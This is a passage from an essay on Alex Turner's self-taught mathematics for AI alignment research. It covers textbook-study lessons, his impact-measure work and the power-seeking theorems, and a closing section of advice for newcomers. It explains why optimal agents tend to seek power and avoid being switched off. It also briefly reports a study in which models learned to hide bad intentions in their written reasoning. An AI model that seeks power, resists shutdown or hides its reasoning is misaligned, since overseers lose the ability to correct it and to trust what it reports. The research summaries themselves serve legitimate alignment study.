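His third lesson was that finishing a whole textbook is usually a big waste of time. He suggested getting 80% of the benefit from the most important 20–40% of the concepts and exercises, then moving on. He had completed books because he feared missing something crucial and wanted to list them on his résumé. He now argued that crucial concepts turn up everywhere, so a reader will notice the gap, which was the opposite of what he had argued in 2018.

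The findings on overlearning support skipping the tenth exercise of a kind the reader can already do, but not skipping a chapter the reader hasn't learned. One commenter objected that people tend to skip the hardest exercises, and there is no reason to think the easier ones are the important 20%. Turner suggested asking an expert what to leave out, which many people teaching themselves cannot easily do. He also limited the advice to readers who want broad knowledge. Someone who still struggles to write proofs may need many more exercises than Turner needed by 2021, because he had already learned to write proofs by doing exercises.

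The fourth lesson was to read easier textbooks, because learning two things at once can take longer than learning one and then the other. Turner's example was a student of fluid mechanics who doesn't know partial differential equations, which describe how quantities change in both space and time. That student has to learn the mathematics and the physical laws written in it, and connect both to rivers and blood pressure. Turner would start with a calculus-free book that explains Archimedes' principle, that the upward force on an object in a fluid equals the weight of the fluid it displaces. The student can use that to understand why logs float and rocks sink, then learn the equations separately, so that they are confused about only one thing at a time.

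His fifth lesson was to be comfortable with approximate models. In 2019 he tried to learn chemistry from a high school textbook and got stuck on chapter two, which described electrons as orbiting the nucleus but said this was wrong. He tried to work out why an electron can have only certain energies, which takes quantum mechanics. The simple account began to feel "fake", and he gradually stopped opening the book. In 2021 he thought he should have noted his confusion, kept reading and corrected the model later, when the flashcards came up again.

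These two lessons rest on Turner's own experience and a plausible argument, and the studies of spacing and interleaving didn't test them. The fifth is risky when combined with Anki, because a student can review an inaccurate card for years without learning anything that would correct it. The lesson works only if the student marks the card as an approximation and eventually looks up the better account.

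### How readers responded

*Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching* drew 77 comments, the most in Turner's series, and readers disagreed most about its advice on spaced repetition. One later reviewer said the post still affected their behaviour and endorsed four of its five lessons, but rejected spaced repetition, which Turner considered the most important. The reviewer had tried several times to build a flashcard habit, each time working out why the last attempt had failed, and had never succeeded.

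Another reader had reviewed 100 to 200 cards consistently for months while studying full time, but forgot much of that material and remembered other things that had never been on cards. But a third found that Anki kept technical details easy enough to recall that projects in mathematics and programming went faster. People who dislike flashcards could get some of the same benefit by returning to old exercises every few months, which is closer to what the experiments in mathematics tested.

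### Did he take his own advice?

Turner's two later book reviews show that he followed most of this advice. For his 2021 review of *Modern Principles of Economics*, he guessed that he had made more than 500 flashcards, covering vocabulary, charts, puzzles and pieces of reasoning. When he got caught up in how a change in demand for one product would affect the rest of the economy, he decided to stick with simple supply and demand curves. But he seems to have read most or all of the 800 pages, and afterwards he thought he could perhaps have skipped some, since he had got little from an advanced chapter on consumer preferences.

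His review contained mistakes despite his cards. When buyers respond more strongly to price than sellers do (demand is more elastic than supply), consumers bear less of a tax because they can more easily stop buying, but he wrote that they bear more. The caption to his diagram, just above that sentence, is correct, so this was probably a slip. In September 2024 he also withdrew a larger claim from the review, that good economic policy had lifted billions of people out of poverty, because the data he had linked were not enough to show it.

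*The Manga Guide to Physiology*, which he reviewed in 2024 or 2025, is about as easy as a textbook gets. He spent about two weeks on it, looking into whatever he didn't understand and adding flashcards liberally. He ended with a list of things that still confused him, such as why water moves towards the side of a membrane with more dissolved particles. He also said he wasn't going to dig any deeper for now into a question about the inner ear, although a question like that had made him give up on chemistry in 2019.

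## Did the mathematics help his research, and would the route serve a newcomer now?

Turner changed his mind about whether someone studying alone would notice a missing idea. In *Turning Up the Heat*, in 2018, he thought they wouldn't. By January 2021, in *Lessons I've Learned from Self-Teaching*, he was joking that nobody wakes up twenty years after studying physics and realises they forgot to learn about force.

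The later argument is right about ideas that a field already uses. Someone who skips injectivity in linear algebra (the property that different inputs to a function always give different outputs) will soon meet the word again and can look it up. The argument is weaker for original research, where the useful idea may be one that nobody has yet applied to the problem. Reading more papers won't show researchers that they need the idea, because no paper will connect it to the problem.

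The 2018 argument is right about that case, but it doesn't justify the way he studied. To suspect that an idea might apply, a researcher has to know roughly what it does, which takes far less work than doing every exercise in the book. A broad survey of mathematics, like the one he was reading in 2021, or colleagues with different backgrounds can protect against unseen gaps with less work than finishing one textbook. The exercises are easier to justify by the other benefit he claimed in 2018, that mathematical maturity makes a person's thinking more rigorous.

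### From reinforcement learning to impact measures

A little over four months into the project, Turner reviewed Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which trains an agent through rewards. He had already taken a course on the subject, and he found most of the exercises either too easy or too laborious to program. But the review shows him using linear algebra. One step in a proof that a learning method converges requires a matrix to be positive definite, which for a symmetric matrix means that all its eigenvalues are positive. Sutton and Barto seemed to say that it was enough for every column to have a nonnegative sum.

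Turner, who a few months earlier had been struggling to remember what an eigenvalue was, answered with a counterexample whose eigenvalues are 3 and −7. One such matrix has rows (−2, 5) and (5, −2). Both columns sum to 3, but the matrix sends (1, −1) to (−7, 7), so one eigenvalue is −7. He then explained why the proof still works. The matrix in the book is symmetric, and each diagonal entry is positive and larger than the combined size of the other entries in its row, which does guarantee positive eigenvalues.

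He then went a month and a half without another review while he worked for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at Berkeley. His main subject was impact measures. Earlier proposals, including his own first attempt, penalised an agent for changing the state of the world. Turner came to think that an event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want, which is why a bomb in an empty desert matters less than one in a city.

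His method, attainable utility preservation, applies a version of this to the agent itself. It gives the agent some extra objectives, which can be random, and estimates how well the agent could pursue each one after a given action and after doing nothing. The penalty grows with the difference between the two estimates. Pushing a crate into a corner where it will stay stuck changes what the agent can do later, so the agent has a reason to go around the crate. These estimates are action values, which take up much of Sutton and Barto's book, and no other textbook he reviewed connects so plainly to his early research.

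The method worked in tiny grid worlds. In 2020 Turner and his colleagues showed that it also worked in a larger, more chaotic game, where the agent had to destroy red dots without disturbing fragile green patterns that weren't part of its reward.

### The power-seeking theorems

Real analysis became useful in his next project. Some alignment researchers had argued informally that agents with very different goals would want the same things as means to those goals, such as resources and not being switched off. In 2019, Turner thought this ought to be provable. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it for optimal policies, which are rules of behaviour that collect as much reward as possible.

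A small example shows the main idea. An agent stands at a fork. Going left takes it to a final state A, and going right takes it to a junction where it can choose between final states B and C. It stays in its final state forever, so in the long run only the reward there matters. Suppose the rewards of A, B and C are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each state has a one in three chance of having the highest reward. Going left is optimal only when A has the highest reward, so going right is optimal two times in three.

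Turner and colleagues define the power of a state s as the agent's average ability to collect reward from there:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

R(s) is the reward at s, and V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from s, where each step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by γ, a number between 0 and 1. The average is over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent doesn't control where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, A has power 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has power 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. Going right is therefore the power-seeking choice, and it is also usually optimal.

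The general result doesn't need independent rewards. Any three different rewards, say 10, 3 and 1, can be assigned to the three states in six ways. A gets the 10 in two of them, so left is best in two and right in four. The proof swaps the rewards of A and B, which turns each assignment where left is best into a different one where right is best. So left can't be best in more assignments than right, and right is also best in the two where C gets the 10.

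The paper's main theorem extends this to sets of long-run behaviours, where each behaviour is a vector of how often the agent visits each state. Suppose that one set contains a copy of another after the states swap labels, and that neither set shares states with the remaining options. Then, for any reward function, at least as many rearrangements of its rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. In Pac-Man, being caught immediately leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible endings open, so survival is optimal under most rearrangements.

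The mathematics overlaps with Turner's reading, but only in part:

- **Linear algebra:** the value of a behaviour is the dot product of its visit vector and the reward vector, and matrices carry out the relabelling.
- **Probability:** power is an average over a distribution of reward functions.
- **Real analysis:** long-run behaviour is a limit as γ approaches 1. Power changes continuously with γ, so an action that strictly seeks power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1.
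- **Abstract algebra:** the set of all rearrangements of a reward function is its orbit under a group of permutations.

Turner's general training in proof probably helped him more with this paper than most of the particular subjects he studied. The paper's central argument is about permutations, but none of the fifteen books he reviewed was about abstract algebra. The main text uses topology only in one technical definition of a limit, and the theorems use none of the computability and logic that the MIRI guide treated as basic. A capable student could look up continuity or orbits in an afternoon, but learning to write long proofs takes longer.

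Turner and colleagues qualified their result. "Most" counts every rearrangement equally, and they pointed out that designers try to specify good rewards rather than choosing them at random. They also showed that an action leading to more power can be less likely to be optimal. In one small environment with uniformly distributed rewards, one action leads to power of 3/4 and its rival to 2/3, yet the first is optimal only a third of the time. Power depends on the average value of the agent's options, which a few very good outcomes can raise, while the chance of being optimal behaves more like a median. Turner repeated the example in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022).

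### What he regretted in 2022

Turner finished his PhD in 2022 and listed his mistakes in *Looking back on my alignment PhD*. One was studying partly to catch up with people he admired, including the alignment researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky, Buck Shlegeris and Paul Christiano. He felt in debt until he knew as much as they did. A list of prerequisites such as analysis and topology also gave him an obvious next step, and he would have felt adrift without one.

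He thought the same wish for comfort had shaped his research. In the summer of 2019 another researcher, Daniel Filan, recommended that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner didn't feel ready and told himself he should read more papers first, which he later called a rationalisation. He kept proving theorems on problems with clear boundaries because finishing them felt good. He concluded that he should have stopped working on impact measures and power-seeking much earlier. He was still proud of having learned so much mathematics.

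One commenter doubted that studying had been a mistake, whatever the motive. Turner agreed that the actions weren't wrong but said the reasons mattered. He had studied to be like Yudkowsky, then LessWrong praised him for it, and he thought the praise had made him more likely to act for respect in future. He offered only introspection as evidence for this theory. More simply, the motive matters because it affects when a person stops studying. Someone trying to equal three admired researchers will always have another subject to learn, whereas someone studying for a particular problem can stop once they are able to work on it.

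Another commenter thought Turner was being too hard on himself. They argued that beginners usually are the ones who have misunderstood, so it makes sense for them to defer at first and gain confidence with experience. Copying productive researchers, in their view, is a fair way to learn what is worth knowing. They worried that newcomers would read the list of mistakes and do the opposite from the start. The worry is reasonable, since Turner had years of training behind him by 2022, when he decided to trust his own judgement.

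A commenter who appears to be Shlegeris felt bad about contributing to the pressure. He had studied science largely because he found it exciting, and guessed that applied mathematics and computer science would have helped him more per hour. He also said that Soares, who had learned a lot of physics, didn't think it had helped his research much.

The sharpest disagreement was over the value of the power-seeking work. A researcher who had also given up on impact measures said the paper helped persuade machine learning researchers that alignment is hard, because they took a formal conference paper more seriously than the older essays. Turner asked readers to imagine a future history that credited his power-seeking work with solving alignment, and found it implausible. The researcher thought it could happen if others used Turner's definitions to build systems without incentives to seek power.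 Turner's test is harsh, as he partly admitted, because very little research would pass it.

### The assumption that exercises couldn't test

By October 2024 Turner had a more specific objection to the power-seeking papers. They treat reward as the agent's goal, but in practice reward is a signal that adjusts a system during training, and the trained system may end up with a different goal. He sometimes imagined retracting *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, in case it misled people into using optimal policies to predict what training would produce. He was still proud of his dissertation's 281 theorems, though, and felt he had made good use of the mathematics he had learned.

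LessWrong commenters disagreed about how far this objection applies. One argued that reward plainly is the target for most of the methods in Sutton and Barto, beginning with the simplest, in which an agent learns which of several slot machines pays best. Another answered that the proofs of convergence to the best policy assume the agent keeps trying everything, which real agents don't have to do. A person can decline to try cocaine because they foresee that it would be rewarding and would change what they want. Turner and his co-authors had themselves warned in the paper that learned policies are rarely optimal, and a follow-up paper extended the argument to a broader class of decision-makers.

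The complaint is about whether the definitions fit the systems people build, not whether the theorems are true. No exercise in Tao or Axler would have raised the question of fit. Filan's end-to-end picture might have, because drawing it would have required explaining how a reward function becomes an agent's goal.

Turner was more relaxed about impact measures. He had expected advanced AI to come from agents trained by reward in simulated games, but language models arrived instead. He now found it hard to imagine that a robot running on a language model would know its owner wanted a clean room and still smash the vases to finish faster. He thought his method might one day make AI agents check with people before taking drastic actions, or that perhaps people could just ask them to.

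At the end of 2022 he switched to experiments, partly because the field was moving so fast, and in 2023 he became a research scientist at Google DeepMind. His best-known later technique, the steering vector, takes a model's internal activations on two contrasting prompts, subtracts the second from the first, and adds the difference back while the model is writing. With the prompts "Love" and "Hate", this makes the text more positive. Dozens of papers followed up on the technique, although he and a colleague failed to raise Gemini's benchmark scores with it. Its core operation is vector addition, which linear algebra textbooks cover in the first chapter. The difficult part was thinking of the experiment, which he did after a similar trick worked on a network that solved mazes.

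### Other people who tried it

Turner's reading order still influenced a later learner after his own reasons for it no longer applied. *In set theory, everything is a set* recounts a learner's own start with Halmos, chosen partly because Soares and Turner had started there and partly to practise proofs on easy material. One exercise was to show that any set X is contained in the set of all subsets of its union. If X = {{1}, {2, 3}}, the union is {1, 2, 3}, and both {1} and {2, 3} are among its subsets. The learner got stuck on sets of numbers, because numbers seem to have no elements to combine, until remembering that numbers are also sets in set theory.

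That is good practice, but readers asked what it was for. One said set theory was worth learning at a shallow level, as a common language for advanced mathematics. Another said that 99% of mathematics doesn't depend on the choice of foundation. The learner replied that set theory wasn't special and that linear algebra would come next, because it seemed to help with everything. Linear algebra would have been the better place to start for someone going into machine learning.

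David Udell studied the same linear algebra book as Turner. His 2023 notes, *Linear Algebra Done Right, Axler*, briefly list definitions and theorems, with no worked exercises and nothing at all for some chapters. He originally wrote that a determinant is negative when an operator flips all the vectors. He corrected the post after a reader pointed out that reversing every vector in a plane is a half-turn, which has determinant +1. Udell would have caught the mistake by working a single exercise in two dimensions. However, Turner had done hundreds of exercises and still left a wrong formula up for six years.

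A third approach starts from the research. *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering* describes how a researcher spent May studying Turner's work, aiming to learn enough for a constructive conversation rather than to master the topic. He studied the theorems of the power-seeking paper in detail but read almost none of the proofs, sent Turner questions on Discord, and then explained the material back to him in calls so that Turner could correct any mistakes. This approach quickly shows which mathematics a research topic needs, something Turner found out only after years of reading, but it wouldn't teach anyone to prove a new theorem.

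### Starting now

A newcomer who worked through Turner's whole reading list today would be preparing for work that few people still do. MIRI has closed the team the list was mainly meant for, and Turner now directs newcomers to a mentor instead of a syllabus. He invites them to apply to MATS, a training programme that pairs them with established researchers, where he has supervised junior researchers since 2023.

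The projects he has mentored there are mostly experiments on neural networks. In one, the team controlled which parts of a network learned from which data, so that they could later remove an unwanted ability by deleting the part that held it. In another, from 2025, the team found that penalising a model only for bad final answers can also teach it to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning. Work like this requires programming and a secure grasp of linear algebra and probability, but rarely Zorn's lemma.

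Slow preparation is also a bigger disadvantage than it was. Turner's PhD took six years. In the news outlet Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Adam Gleave, founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that academic computer science isn't set up to train frontier models. The same article quotes a researcher named Krueger on the widespread feeling that studying the best models requires a job in industry. But the article also reports that access varies even there, and that some company employees say they have little more than academics do. So a newcomer needn't wait for a job at a large company, but spending a year on textbooks before working with a model would be hard to justify.

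AI systems now prove major theorems, which weakens the case for learning to write proofs in order to contribute theorems. The case for learning to read proofs is weakened less. A researcher who has worked through the fork with three final states by hand knows that "most reward functions" refers to a count of rearrangements, and can ask whether anyone chooses rewards that way. A correct machine-written proof of the same theorem wouldn't answer that question. Judging the answer also takes some knowledge of how people train models, which is a reason to study the mathematics alongside a project.

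AI can also do some of what Turner's commenters did for him. A student could ask a model to look for flaws in a proof, and it could find one like the flaw in Turner's convergence proof. Asking for the finished proof is risky, since Turner improved by attempting hundreds of proofs himself. His rule of working alone for a while before looking for a hint still applies when the hints come from an AI.
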